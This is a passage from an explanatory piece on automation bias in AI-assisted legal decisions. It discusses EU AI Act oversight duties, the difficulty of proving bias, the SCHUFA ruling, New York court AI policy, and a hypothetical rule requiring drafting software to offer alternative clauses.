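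The provider also controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the organisation using the system decides how many cases each person reviews and how quickly. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the two articles together, so that the organisation must also address the causes it controls. On that reading, a court that gave its staff four minutes per file would have to address that time pressure itself.

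Providers could also go too far and encourage people to reject correct output. The Act doesn't mention this risk, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to a transfer of power to machines. Those mistakes would harm the organisation and the people whose cases it decides, not the provider.

### Why bias is hard to prove

It is seldom possible to tell from a single bad decision that automation bias caused it, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of one kind of error without AI, and a claimant argues that a tool raised this to 60%. For an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, people using the tool would have to review about 97 of its wrong outputs, and people working alone would have to review the same number of cases. If one in 20 of the tool's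 outputs is wrong, someone would have to check about 1,940 outputs to find those 97.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses instead. An expert could examine the working conditions and the system's records, including how long each decision took. If a judge approved a 30-page draft in 40 seconds, that would be good evidence that the judge had not read it. But the records would not show whether a judge who spent an hour on the draft had still been anchored by it.

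An expert checking a judicial decision may also have no correct answer to compare it with, because only another legal procedure, such as an appeal, can establish that the decision was wrong.

EU data protection law has a different test, based on how the person used the output rather than what they knew about automation bias. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it, even when an employee has the formal power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could still count as automated even if the overseer knew about the bias. Applying this test requires proof of how much the decision depended on the machine.

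### What a rule about options would have to specify

None of Opinion 512, Part 161, the English guidance and Article 14 requires software to offer alternatives. The word "options" appears in Part 161 only in its definition of AI. The New York State Unified Court System's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence found rules elsewhere that ban AI in court papers, require disclosure or certification, or remind lawyers of the risks. These rules all govern the person filing the paper, not the design of the software.

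Article 14 comes closest to a rule about design, because it requires "appropriate human-machine interface tools", but it leaves the details to providers and technical standards. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies.

One idea in the New York committee's report could make automation bias worse. Its subcommittee on bias suggests that overriding an AI recommendation could trigger a structured review, to stop people from introducing their own prejudices when they use a neutral tool. The unexplained racial gap in Virginia's sentences shows why this might be useful. But if people face extra scrutiny only when they disagree with the AI, agreeing becomes easier.

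Suppose a regulator required drafting software to show lawyers at least two alternatives before producing a contract clause. To prevent padding, the rule would need the limits discussed earlier. It should apply only to choices that depend on the client's aims, require alternatives that could lead to different results for the client, and allow a single clause when the software finds no suitable second one. It would also have to settle these points:

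1. **Recommendations.** The rule must either allow or forbid the software to recommend one of the options. If it allows this, many lawyers may simply accept the recommendation.
2. **Records.** The software should record whether the lawyer chose one of the options or wrote another clause.
3. **Testing.** For questions with a right answer, testers could plant errors and measure how many lawyers catch and how many correct answers they spoil. For choices that depend on the client's aims, they would need another measure, such as expert ratings of how well the final clause serves the client.

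It is also unclear who could impose such a rule. Courts and professional regulators can discipline lawyers, but they generally have no power over software companies. The AI Act governs software companies, but its high-risk duties seldom cover a private lawyer's tools. A professional regulator could tell lawyers to use only software that meets certain conditions, though it would have to decide which products qualify.

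A court system has more control over the software its own staff use. Since October 2025, New York's judges and court employees have been allowed to use generative AI programs only if they are on an approved list. Approval currently means that a program is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. The court system could add interface requirements for approval and test them on its own staff before anyone imposed them on lawyers.
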